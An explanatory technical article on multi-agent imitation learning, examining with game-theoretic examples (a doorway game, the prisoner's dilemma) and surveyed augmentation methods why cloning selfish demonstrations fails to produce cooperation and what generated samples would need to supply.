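# Learning Cooperative Policies from Selfish Demonstrations through Data Augmentation

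## What is a selfish demonstration, and what would it mean to learn cooperation from one?

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying recorded behaviour. Engineers use it when they can show what they want more easily than they can write it as a numerical goal, as with driving in traffic or working in a kitchen alongside someone else. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out that designers do not generally intend the learner to outperform the expert that supplied the recordings. If that expert pursued only its own goal, a faithful copy will too. The question is whether such recordings can still produce cooperation if someone adds generated samples to them before training and leaves concern for others out of the learner's objective.

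Learning cooperation from selfish demonstrations would be useful because recordings of people pursuing their own ends are plentiful, while recordings of people cooperating well are hard to collect. One person doing one job alone is much easier to record than a team. Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Joint Demonstrations* that recording a team takes one human operator per agent, and that any change in the number or type of agents means collecting a new set of demonstrations.

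### Policies, demonstrations and cloning

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This probability is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the action and $s$ is the situation (or "state"). A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions an expert took in them. The expert may be a person or another program.

Behavioural cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. It treats copying as a prediction problem: given the situation, predict the expert's action. From all the policies available, the learner picks the one that makes the recorded actions most probable,

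$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded situation-action pairs. The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum, and it heavily penalises a policy that gives almost no probability to something the expert did. When the situations and actions are few enough to list, the problem has an exact answer, which Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, write as a ratio of counts:

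$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}.$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times the situation $s$ occurs in the data, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the expert took action $a$ there. If the expert came to a door a hundred times and walked through every time, the cloned policy walks through with probability 1. If a situation never occurs, the denominator is zero, so Freihaut and colleagues make every action equally likely. The situations and actions that do occur form the support of the data, and outside it a cloned policy has no expert behavior to copy.

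### Several agents at once

Cooperation takes at least two agents, and the standard way to model them is a Markov game: several agents act in a shared, changing environment, each with its own reward. The model has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ that gives the probability of each next state after the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each agent $i$ has a reward function $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. At every step all agents act simultaneously, each collects its reward, and the state changes. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that agent $i$'s value under the joint policy $\pi$ is

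$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

With a single agent, this reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards.

What counts as a good policy for one agent now depends on the others. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most it can get while the others keep theirs, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Exploitability, or the Nash gap, measures how far a set of policies falls short of that. It is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone:

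$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \left( \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \right),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. An exploitability of zero means that nobody has a reason to change. It does not mean that anybody is well off.

Two one-step games show how far welfare and exploitability can diverge. In the doorway game, two agents reach a narrow door from opposite sides, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 10 and the second gets 8. If both go, they jam the door and get 2 each, and if both wait, they get 5 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

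| Game | Outcome | Rewards | Welfare | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | one goes, one waits | 10 and 8 | 18 | 0 |
| Doorway | both wait | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Doorway | both go | 2 and 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | one defects | 5 and 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |

At the door, the outcome with the highest welfare is stable, meaning that neither agent gains by changing only its own action, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the only stable outcome has the lowest welfare.

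Multi-agent imitation learning, the field that studies copying in such games, developed around recordings of groups. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave it an early general framework in which several experts interact in one environment, each with its own and possibly conflicting reward. The learner fits one policy per expert, using classifiers trained to distinguish its behaviour from the experts'. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, sort the methods by what they fit. Cloning fits the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function that would explain the behaviour, then trains a policy on it. Adversarial methods such as Song's match the occupancy measure, which is how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. Researchers have applied these methods to autonomous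 driving and to robots that work near one another. Groups pose a particular problem because a game can have several equilibria (the doorway game has one for each agent who might go first), and the right action for one agent depends on which equilibrium the others are playing. Recent theoretical work therefore studies how exploitable the copies are, as well as the value gap, which is how much reward they lose relative to the experts. Freihaut and colleagues and Bergerault and colleagues both assume that the experts already play a Nash equilibrium. This is reasonable if the aim is stability, but it also means that mutual defection counts as a flawless demonstration of how to play the prisoner's dilemma.

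### Two meanings of cooperation

The doorway game is a coordination problem, in which agents gain by fitting their actions together. The two agents may disagree a little about who should go first, since going first earns a reward of 10 and waiting earns 8, but once they have settled the order, neither gains by changing its action. The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes social dilemmas as a tension between individual and collective rationality. It divides research on cooperation into work on teams that share one reward and work on "mixed-motive" groups, whose members each have their own. This division doesn't quite match the one between coordination problems and social dilemmas, because in the doorway game each agent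 has its own reward but neither is tempted to betray the other.

At the door, agents jam because they lack information. An agent that cares only about its own reward will wait once it learns that the other is about to go, because waiting earns it 8 instead of 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing what the other will do doesn't change a self-interested agent's choice. It defects if it expects cooperation, for 5 instead of 3, and also if it expects defection, for 1 instead of 0. A training method could therefore prevent every jam at the door by making agents better at anticipating one another, without changing their behaviour in the dilemma.

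The same improvement in ability can make agents more cooperative in one setting and less cooperative in another. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train self-interested agents in two simulated worlds. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself. The agents left each other alone when apples were abundant and fired more as apples became scarce. In the second world, Wolfpack, cooperation requires close coordination. Agents able to carry out more complex strategies cooperated more in Wolfpack, but in Gathering they tried to hit each other with the beam more often, regardless of how scarce apples were. These agents learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, and Wolfpack is a richer game than the doorway, so the result is only an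 analogy for imitation learning.

One way to check any reported gain in cooperation is to ask whether a purely self-interested agent, well informed about its partners, would have behaved the same way. If so, the method has solved a coordination problem, which can be valuable, but the result doesn't show whether the agent would cooperate when it could gain more by acting selfishly.

### Three kinds of selfish demonstration

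"Selfish" covers a similar range of cases. The mildest is an expert that is selfish only because it was recorded alone. Yu and colleagues call such recordings personalized demonstrations. The expert performs one agent's task with the same map, actions, and view of its own position as in the team task, but the transitions differ because no other agent is there to occupy a square. Ueki and Takadama (2024) give a clear example in *Multi-Agent Archive-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Improving Suboptimal Experts*. Two agents cross a maze from opposite top corners to opposite bottom corners, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty that depends on the distance to it, and a penalty of 100 for a collision. Ueki and Takadama trained each expert alone, so the collision penalty never applied, and the experts collide when they share a map. Likewise, experts recorded alone in the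 doorway game always go, which is the right choice when no one else is there.

When self-interested experts are recorded together, the recording also contains their reactions to one another, and what it shows depends on the game. Two experts who meet at the door every day will probably have settled on who goes first, in which case their recording already demonstrates cooperation in the coordination sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish experts always defect. A recording of skilled Gathering players when apples are scarce would show frequent tagging.

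Some experts go further and give up some of their own reward to reduce someone else's, so "selfish" describes them only loosely. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) place all these motives on one scale using an altruism weight, which multiplies others' rewards before an agent adds them to its own. The weight is positive for prosocial agents, zero for purely selfish ones, and negative for antagonistic ones. They tested slightly antisocial demonstrators, with weights between −0.25 and 0, in a simulated kitchen where a chef can pass ingredients to a colleague or block the cooking pot.

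These motives can produce identical actions. Suppose two experts at the door each give the other's reward a weight of −1, so that each maximises its own reward minus the other's. Against a partner who goes, going scores 2 − 2 = 0 and waiting scores 8 − 10 = −2. Against a partner who waits, going scores 10 − 8 = 2 and waiting scores 5 − 5 = 0. Both therefore always go, and their recorded actions match those of two harmless experts filmed on separate days. In the prisoner's dilemma, spite and plain self-interest both produce constant defection. Villin and Dimitrakakis make the general point that the same behaviour can come from a desire to help, to harm or to manipulate. The motive matters to anyone hoping to repair the data, because the solo expert would have waited if it had seen someone coming, while the spiteful one would have gone anyway.

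### What the added samples would have to do

Data augmentation means adding generated or altered samples to a training set. A cloned policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the samples for that situation, so the effect of adding samples is easy to calculate. If the training set has a hundred samples of going at a door, adding fifty samples of waiting at the same door lowers the probability of going from 1 to two thirds. Changing the policy is therefore easy, but it is difficult to know which samples to add.

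Augmentation usually extends the expert's own judgement. *An Improved Data Augmentation Scheme for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation* (2023), a paper on automatic control, takes each state where the expert has given an answer, infers what the expert would have done in nearby states, and adds those inferences as new samples. *Multi-Agent Behavior Retrieval* (2023) takes a related approach but searches for samples instead of generating them. Its robots learn from a small set of well-coordinated demonstrations and similar ones retrieved from a large store of earlier cooperative tasks, so the data includes teamwork from the start.

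Neither recipe carries over directly to selfish data. More samples of what the solo expert did at the door would only show it going ahead, and more samples of what the selfish expert would do in the prisoner's dilemma would only show it defecting. At the door, adding a sample of waiting when someone is coming is still faithful to the expert, which would have waited if that situation had come up in the recording. In the dilemma, however, the selfish expert would reject cooperation under any circumstances the game allows. Adding a sample of cooperation therefore overrules the expert, and the reason for doing so must come from somewhere other than the expert's own goal.

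The closest precedent for the idea is a 2020 conference paper by Fukumoto, Tadokoro and Takadama on learning from a selfish expert and an archive of its behaviour. According to Villin and Dimitrakakis, it showed that adding generated samples to the expert data can induce cooperative policies from selfish demonstrations, without an explicit model of altruism. Takadama's later paper with Ueki also relies on an archive of generated behaviour, but there cooperation means that two agents cross a maze without colliding. If the 2020 paper studies the same kind of cooperation, its result is evidence about avoiding collisions and doesn't show whether the method would work in the prisoner's dilemma.

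## Why does copying selfish experts fail, even with more of the same data?

Behavioural cloning reproduces how often the expert took each action, and its objective doesn't include anyone's reward. More recordings of selfish experts therefore produce a more accurate copy of selfish behaviour.

### What a clone converges to

Suppose the experts follow a fixed policy $\pi_E$. As recordings accumulate, the average log-probability that cloning maximises in a situation $s$ approaches

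$$\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s) = -H\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

$H$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the expert's choice, and the learner cannot change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the learner's probabilities equal the expert's and positive otherwise. The total is highest when $\pi = \pi_E$, so the clone converges to the expert's frequencies.

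Selfish experts in the prisoner's dilemma always defect, so a policy cloned from them defects with probability 1, however many rounds it has seen. Two such clones earn 1 each, for a total welfare of 2 out of a possible 6. More data changes the estimated defection rate only if the experts' choices vary. If they defect in 90% of rounds, the standard error of the estimate falls from 3 percentage points with 100 rounds to 0.3 with 10,000, but the estimate still converges to 90%.

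Experts recorded alone always go when they are at the door. If a clone observes only that it is at the door, two clones both go and jam, giving a welfare of 4 out of a possible 18. If a clone also observes the other agent, it faces a situation that never appears in solo recordings, however many are collected, so the result depends on how the learner handles unfamiliar situations. The counting formula defaults to making going and waiting equally likely, which gives an average welfare of 12.5. This large improvement comes from random choice, not from anything learned from the expert. A neural network has no such default and extrapolates from the situations it has seen, in all of which the expert went ahead.

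Human players are less predictable than these experts. In an early study of cloned human play, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, pooled 168,386 decisions from experiments in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for real money. They kept the 8,257 sequences of play with a full enough history, trained on 8,000 of them and tested on the other 257. The humans' cooperation rate fell from about 70% to about 40% as play went on. (Repetition gives even a self-interested player a reason to cooperate, since the other player can retaliate, so these rates don't measure altruism.)

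During training, each algorithm chose an action and received feedback on whether the human had chosen the same one. Two simple algorithms that ignore the history of play, UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, tracked the decline in human cooperation. Contextual bandits, which react to the current situation, mostly settled on a fixed rate of cooperation. The reinforcement-learning algorithms, which also take later situations into account, learned to defect almost always. EXP3 and EXP4 stayed at 50% cooperation and had misleadingly low prediction errors, probably because the human average was never far from 50%.

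The best clones in Lin and colleagues' comparison thus copied the decline in cooperation. The reinforcement-learning clones cooperated far less than the people they imitated, perhaps partly because of the training feedback. If humans defect 60% of the time in some situation, a learner that always defects matches them 60% of the time, whereas one that defects 60% of the time at random matches them only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), so feedback for matching favours exaggerating the majority choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because the majority choice in the early rounds was to cooperate.

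A model that draws on data beyond the choices of the people it simulates can cooperate more than they do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), language models played 100 rounds and generally cooperated more than a human comparison group, especially when their opponents were shuffled. Because the models weren't trained to copy those players, the extra cooperation must have come from something other than the players' recorded choices.

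### What the usual augmentations repair

Engineers often add samples to demonstrations to keep a policy trained on them from drifting off course. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. Because each mistake also affects later steps, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger and DART are two well-known remedies. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert provides the actions it would take in the situations the learner reached, and these examples are added to the training set. The error then grows only in proportion to the task's length. DART adds noise while the expert performs the task, so that the demonstrations include the expert getting back on course.

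*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) generates such recoveries without disturbing the expert. The method takes states recorded while an expert was correcting the robot, shifts them by an amount matched to the robot's typical errors, and labels each shifted state with a smooth movement back to the expert's path. In a two-dimensional simulation of an arm reaching past obstacles, plain cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. The expert's corrections alone raised this to 79.9% after one round and 87.3% after five, and the generated samples added 2.8 points on average. In a more realistic simulation of reaching an engine lever, the method scored 68.8% after one round, against 58.0% for plain cloning, but only 63.4% after the second. The lever results are noisy, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points over three runs. In both tasks, the expert was a path-planning program.

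When the expert is a program, the learner can also ask it more questions. Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022), in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, take a recorded state $s$, add a small random change $\delta$, and ask the expert for a new action:

$$a' \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s + \delta).$$

A naive version of this method changes the state but keeps the old action. On simulated tasks such as making a humanoid body run, the queries produced good performance from far fewer recorded trajectories, while the naive version did about as well as plain cloning. The right action usually changes when the state does, so repeating the old one taught the learner little.

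These methods work because they supply actions for situations missing from the recordings. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four tabletop tasks with real robots, starting some trials from failed positions. With 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, the robots never recovered from a failed start. Adding 300 recordings of humans doing the task successfully left the recovery rate at 0%. Replacing these with 50 recordings of the robot recovering from failure raised it to 52.5%, and the full method, which also uses 300 human recoveries, reached 85.0%. The human recordings don't train the robot's movements directly, so this is not a pure test of adding more robot data. They did raise the success rate from ordinary starts from 37.5% to 45.0%, and they also improved recovery once the training set contained some robot recoveries.

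Clones of human players have similar gaps. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) examines a clone trained on 1,700 human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The clone picked up widely shared conventions, which had plenty of data. It also copied the human habit of occasionally playing a card that nobody had hinted at, but didn't learn when humans do this. In one test, when it played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5% of the time. The human players were already cooperating, so even cooperative data doesn't guarantee that a clone will cooperate well.

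Mirroring demonstrations fills gaps in the data without further input from the expert. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe et al., 2025) trained a robot to move among pedestrians using 11 hours of recordings from a university campus. It flipped the positions of the robot, the people and the path from left to right, and reversed the robot's turns. With mirroring, removing every clockwise path from the training data made almost no difference in simulation, though it badly hurt plain cloning. The full training method raised success from 27.8% to 98.1% in simulation and from 38% to 79% on the real robot. Mirroring was among the three most important changes behind those gains, but others contributed too.

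*MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer comparison, using a robot arm. It mirrors the camera images together with the arm's position and movements. A policy trained mostly on moving a toy from right to left, with only five demonstrations of the reverse, succeeded in 83.3% of the reversed trials with mirroring and 3.3% without. *RoboRecast* (2026) changes the layout of the scene instead. Policies trained on 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded 22.5% of the time. Training on 50 simulated reconstructions gave 13.8%, and adding 50 versions with altered layouts raised this to 30.0%.

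The full title of *RoboRecast* describes its augmentation as "intent-preserving", which also fits the other methods. Han and colleagues write that cloning encodes the task's objectives implicitly in the demonstrated behaviour. A mirrored movement serves the same objective on the other side of the table, and a recovery movement leads back to the path the expert chose. Preserving the expert's aim is useful when that aim is to stack blocks, but when it is selfish, the same methods make the learner more reliably selfish.

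For example, suppose a clone trained on selfish experts cooperates by mistake in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It has drifted from the recorded behavior, and a training sample that returned it to the experts' path would teach it to defect again. Asking the experts what to do would also teach it to defect, because they defect whatever the other player does.

Asking the expert what to do could help at the door, because even a selfish expert would wait for someone it saw coming. But small random changes to a recording of the expert alone won't put another person in the doorway. Someone has to add that person deliberately, and the expert must still be available to answer, which is impossible if only the recording remains.

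### Why symmetry leaves defection in place

Mirroring belongs to a wider family of methods that transform situations and actions together, and its effect on a clone has an exact formula. Let $g$ be a reversible transformation that turns situation $s$ into $gs$ and action $a$ into $ga$. The identity, which changes nothing, counts as one of these transformations and keeps the original data in the set. If each transformed copy of the data has weight $w_g$, the count for action $a$ in situation $s$ becomes

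$$N'(s,a) = \sum_g w_g\, N(g^{-1}s,\, g^{-1}a),$$

because a sample that ends up at $(s,a)$ started at $(g^{-1}s, g^{-1}a)$. Each original count equals the number of visits to that situation times the fraction of visits on which the expert took that action. Dividing $N'(s,a)$ by the new total for $s$ gives the cloned policy:

$$\hat\pi'(a \mid s) = \sum_g \lambda_g(s)\, \hat\pi_E(g^{-1}a \mid g^{-1}s), \qquad \lambda_g(s) = \frac{w_g\, N(g^{-1}s)}{\sum_h w_h\, N(h^{-1}s)}.$$

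Here $\hat\pi_E$ is the policy cloned from the original recordings. The weights $\lambda_g(s)$ are never negative and add up to 1, so the new policy is a weighted average of transformed copies of the expert's policy. (A neural network only approximates these frequencies, but it is fitting the same data.)

Now suppose every transformation turns defection into defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the two players does this, since a defecting left-hand player becomes a defecting right-hand player. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game, a beam that hits another player still hits that player when the recording is mirrored. If the experts always defect, every term in the average gives defection a probability of 1, so the clone always defects too. If the experts sometimes cooperate, the clone's cooperation rate lies between the lowest and highest rates in the recorded situations that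 contribute to the average. For example, if they cooperate 5% of the time in one situation and 20% in its mirror image, with equally many samples of each, the clone cooperates 12.5% of the time in both.

A programmer could get around this by relabelling "defect" as "cooperate". But the relabelled game would have different rewards, so the change isn't a symmetry of the original game. Nothing in the recordings justifies the relabelling, so the preference for cooperation would come from the programmer.

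Using symmetry to add data can even damage cooperation already in the data. Suppose that when two experts meet at a door, the left-hand one always goes first, the right-hand one always waits, and welfare is 18. Swapping the agents adds an equal number of samples in which the right-hand one goes first. Each agent's clone now goes half the time, and because the clones choose independently, both go and jam in a quarter of their meetings and both wait in another quarter. Average welfare falls to 12.5. A single policy that chose both agents' actions together could avoid this by alternating between the two good arrangements, but separate policies have no shared signal for coordinating on the same one.

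Zhuang and colleagues suspect that a similar conflict explains some small losses in their single-robot experiments. With 500 demonstrations of a three-part assembly task, mirroring lowered one policy's success rate from 64.0% to 61.3%. They suggest that mirrored samples can pair nearly identical scenes with different movements, and that the extra data makes up for this when demonstrations are scarce but not when they are plentiful.

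### Two games that leave the same recording

The symmetry result covers only one family of methods, but no generator can reliably extract cooperation from selfish recordings alone. Two different games can produce identical recordings and still require opposite behaviour.

In a game we'll call the independent game, an agent earns 1 for defecting and nothing for cooperating, whatever the other agent does. The two actions have the same names as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here cooperating helps nobody.

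| Outcome | Rewards in the prisoner's dilemma | Welfare | Rewards in the independent game | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| one defects | 5 and 0 | 5 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

Selfish experts always defect in both games, so their recordings show the same actions. Adding rewards to the recordings would not distinguish the games either, because each player receives 1 in every round of both. But the best joint behaviour is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual defection in the independent game.

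A method that uses only the recordings receives the same input in both cases, so it must produce the same policy. (If it involves chance, it produces the same distribution of policies.) Let $x$ be the resulting probability that both agents cooperate, $y$ the probability that exactly one does, and $z$ the probability that neither does, so that $x + y + z = 1$. The average welfare lost, compared with the best possible, is

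$$6 - (6x + 5y + 2z) = y + 4z$$

in the prisoner's dilemma and

$$2 - (y + 2z) = 2x + y$$

in the independent game. The two losses add up to $2x + 2y + 4z = 2 + 2z$, which is never less than 2. Any such method must therefore lose at least 1 unit of welfare in one of the games. Always cooperating is perfect in the prisoner's dilemma and loses everything in the independent game. Always defecting is perfect in the independent game and loses 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. The size of the data set appears nowhere in the argument, so collecting more rounds doesn't help.

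Solo recordings have the same problem even when nobody faces a social dilemma. A second door might be wide enough for two people to pass at once and earn 10 each. Experts who arrive alone walk through both doors the same way, but two agents should take turns at the narrow door and go together at the wide one. Generating the right joint samples therefore requires knowing how wide the door is.

A generator that succeeds in both games of such a pair must therefore use information from outside the recordings, such as the rules of the game, a simulator or a designer's judgement.

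Richer data would weaken this argument. If the experts occasionally cooperated by accident and the data included rewards, a learner could tell the two games apart, because a lone defector would receive 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the independent game. With enough accidents, it could fill in the whole table of rewards. It would still need to be told to maximise the sum of those rewards, because each expert was maximising only its own.

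## How can a selfish demonstration be turned into a cooperative training sample?

Turning a selfish demonstration into a cooperative training sample requires deciding what the expert should have done instead and adding that to the training set. The 2020 conference paper by Fukumoto, Tadokoro and Takadama appears to present the only published method that starts from self-interested experts, adds generated samples, and ends with a cooperative policy whose objective still includes no concern for others. However, research on driving, robot navigation and social dilemmas has produced most of the components.

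In the closest result, Villin and Dimitrakakis used only antisocial kitchen demonstrations to obtain partners anywhere from adversarial to altruistic, but they did it by setting an explicit altruism weight. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021) also works through rewards, training its cars by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Another vehicle managed to merge onto the highway in most episodes when the cars' rewards included terms for cooperation and sympathy, but usually failed when the cars were egoistic.

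Other driving research does add samples, but for a different purpose. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) treats the recorded paths of nearby cars as extra expert demonstrations, choosing cars by how far their heading deviates. The resulting planner had fewer collisions and performed competitively with 10% of the original data. *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs* (2024) adds counterfactual examples to expert driving and reports more completed routes, with fewer collisions and traffic violations. Neither paper measures cooperation, and a driver can avoid collisions without ever letting anyone merge.

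In robot navigation, *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) leaves the demonstrations unchanged and adds a game-theoretic model of how agents interact. With 50 demonstrations, its policy performed about as well as the ground-truth policy. However, those demonstrations showed several agents together, so they already contained the interaction that solo recordings lack.

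### The procedure, step by step

Putting these parts together gives a procedure with six steps. At the doorway, starting from experts who each crossed alone, it would go like this:

1. Find a conflict. Lay two recordings over the same map and look for moments when both agents need the same space. Here, both step into the door at once.
2. Generate an alternative. Change one agent's "go" to "wait", or produce a new path for it.
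3. Check that it could happen. The waiting agent needs somewhere to stand, and the other agent must still be able to get through.
4. Judge the result by a standard that takes in more than the expert's own reward.
5. Add the sample, describing the situation in a way that includes the other agent.
6. Retrain, then test the policy with partners, because changing one agent's behaviour changes the situations the others face.

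Robotics researchers already run most of this loop for single robots. In Antotsiou, Ciliberto and Kim (2021), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Trajectorial Augmentation and Correction*, the generator starts by adding random noise to an expert's actions. This often ruins the demonstration: in their example, a robot hand that had opened a door now fails to. A correction network then takes the current state $s$ and the distorted action $a'$ and produces a corrected action $a$. Its training loss is

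$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] + \lambda\,\|a - a'\|^2.$$

$D$ is the output of a classifier that tries to tell expert behaviour from generated behaviour, and it is high when the behaviour looks like the expert's. The first term pulls the correction towards the expert's behaviour, and the second keeps it near the distorted action so that the new demonstrations aren't all the same. A test at the end of each trajectory discards the failures, and an imitation learner trains on the rest. Antotsiou and colleagues point out that this test gives only one yes-or-no result per trajectory, which is too little to train a reinforcement learner well but enough for a filter.

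The natural way to add cooperation is to change that success test. Barging past someone counts as a success if the test only checks whether the agent got through the door, but it fails if both agents must get through without jamming. The rest of the loop could stay nearly the same, except that the correction network would now work against cooperation, because its loss favours actions similar to those of the expert, who never waited.

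Checking that a sample is possible usually requires a simulator. In *Dream to Manipulate*, Barcellona, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024) build a digital replica of a robot's workspace from video and connect it to a physics engine. They rotate and shift the objects together with the demonstrated movements, and use the replica to verify that the new movements still complete the task. They also check the replica by replaying the original demonstration in it, which should end in a similar final state. A real robot arm trained this way learned new tasks from one example per task variation.

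*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states that, in general, synthetic data saves effort only when the generated action and outcome labels remain valid. It describes a system that expanded roughly 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks. The system adapts a movement to a new scene, executes it, and, if the whole task succeeds, stores what the robot actually did.

When a scene includes a second agent, a replica must predict that agent's reactions as well as the physics, such as whether the other person at a doorway speeds up, slows down or stops when the first one waits. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), another survey, calls this requirement, counterfactual validity, the most fundamental concern about multi-agent imitation. It recommends testing how simulated drivers react when a car leaves its recorded path.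 Solo recordings contain no reactions, so a designer has to assume them or take them from another source, such as a learned simulator.

### Recombining recorded scenes

A second agent can also come from another recording. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, a way to splice recordings together for reinforcement learning. It builds on the observation that things in a scene usually affect each other only now and then. In billiards, any ball can hit any other, but at most moments the balls are rolling independently. If two recordings each contain a ball rolling freely, CoDA can replace one ball's path with the other's, and the result is still a scene that could have happened.

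The algorithm takes two recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. For each, it computes a mask, a table marking which parts of the next state depend on which parts of the current state and action. Parts with no connection between them are candidates for swapping. After a swap, the algorithm recomputes the mask for the new combination and discards the combination if the parts now interact, as they would if the swap put two balls on a collision course. With $n$ samples of a scene that has $m$ independent parts, there are up to $n^m$ combinations, so 100 samples with two independent parts can yield 10,000.

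Adding recombined samples helped a lot in a simulated game of Pong, even though the scene has just three parts (two paddles and a ball). With 25,000 recorded samples, the agent succeeded 13.2% of the time. Adding an equal number of recombined samples raised this to 43.8%, about as good as 75,000 recorded samples alone. The gain shrank as the amount of recorded data grew. At 250,000 recorded samples, the best mixture, with three recombined samples for every recorded one, raised success from 78.2% to 87.8%. A five-to-one mixture did slightly worse, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to the training data drifting away from the original distribution.

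The mask can come from a trained network or a simple rule. In a task of sliding two pucks onto targets, a rule that treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent was enough. In a world of bouncing shapes, a learned mask sped up training, but the true mask worked even better. The agent did poorly when Pitis and colleagues used the same network to predict what would happen next, instead of only to decide what could be swapped, which suggests that it is easier to learn that two things don't affect each other than to predict exactly what each will do.

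*MoCoDA* (2022) extends the idea with such predictions. The designer chooses which combinations of states and actions to cover, a learned model predicts the next state for each, and a reinforcement learner trains on the result. CoDA is the special case in which the next states come from recorded fragments.

CoDA has a limitation when the demonstrations come from a selfish expert walking through a door. Suppose someone splices together two solo walks that end in the doorway. The algorithm accepts the moments when the walkers are far apart and discards the moment when both step into the door, because from then on each walker's progress depends on the other. Pitis and colleagues note that their method biases the data towards scenes without interaction, but the selfish expert already behaved well in those scenes. A learned model could in principle fill in the encounter, but solo recordings contain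 no jams for it to learn from.

These methods are also difficult to use for imitation, because a behavioural clone copies the action in every sample. If someone splices a pedestrian into the path of a solo expert and keeps the expert's old action, the clone learns to keep walking when someone is in the way. In reinforcement learning, a sample records what happened after an action, and a reward shows whether that was good, so the learner can use even a terrible action to learn what to avoid. Pitis and colleagues recalculate the reward after each splice, using either the true reward function or a learned one. An imitation learner would instead need a recalculated action, which the recording doesn't contain.

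Another way to build joint scenes is to add agents one at a time. *MASTARS* (2026) generates each agent's trajectory around those already in the scene, guided by subgoals, and evaluates the generated data for coordination, diversity and coherence. At the door, this would give the second agent a reason to wait, since the first would already have a path through. But *MASTARS* conditions its subgoals on return, the total reward collected over a trajectory, and trains reinforcement learners on multi-agent benchmarks. Solo recordings have no joint return, so applying the method to them would require defining one.

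### Synthetic experts

A generator can also produce new samples from scratch. A diffusion model adds noise to real data, learns to remove it, and then creates new samples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SD2AIL*, apply this to pairs of states and actions, and use the same model to score the results:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-L(s,a,t)\big).$$

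Here $L(s,a,t)$ is the model's error in predicting the noise added to the pair at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The model makes small errors on pairs that resemble the expert's data, so their score is close to 1. A generated pair is added to the training set if its score is higher than the average for real expert pairs. The learner then tries actions in the simulator and earns reward for behaviour with a high score.

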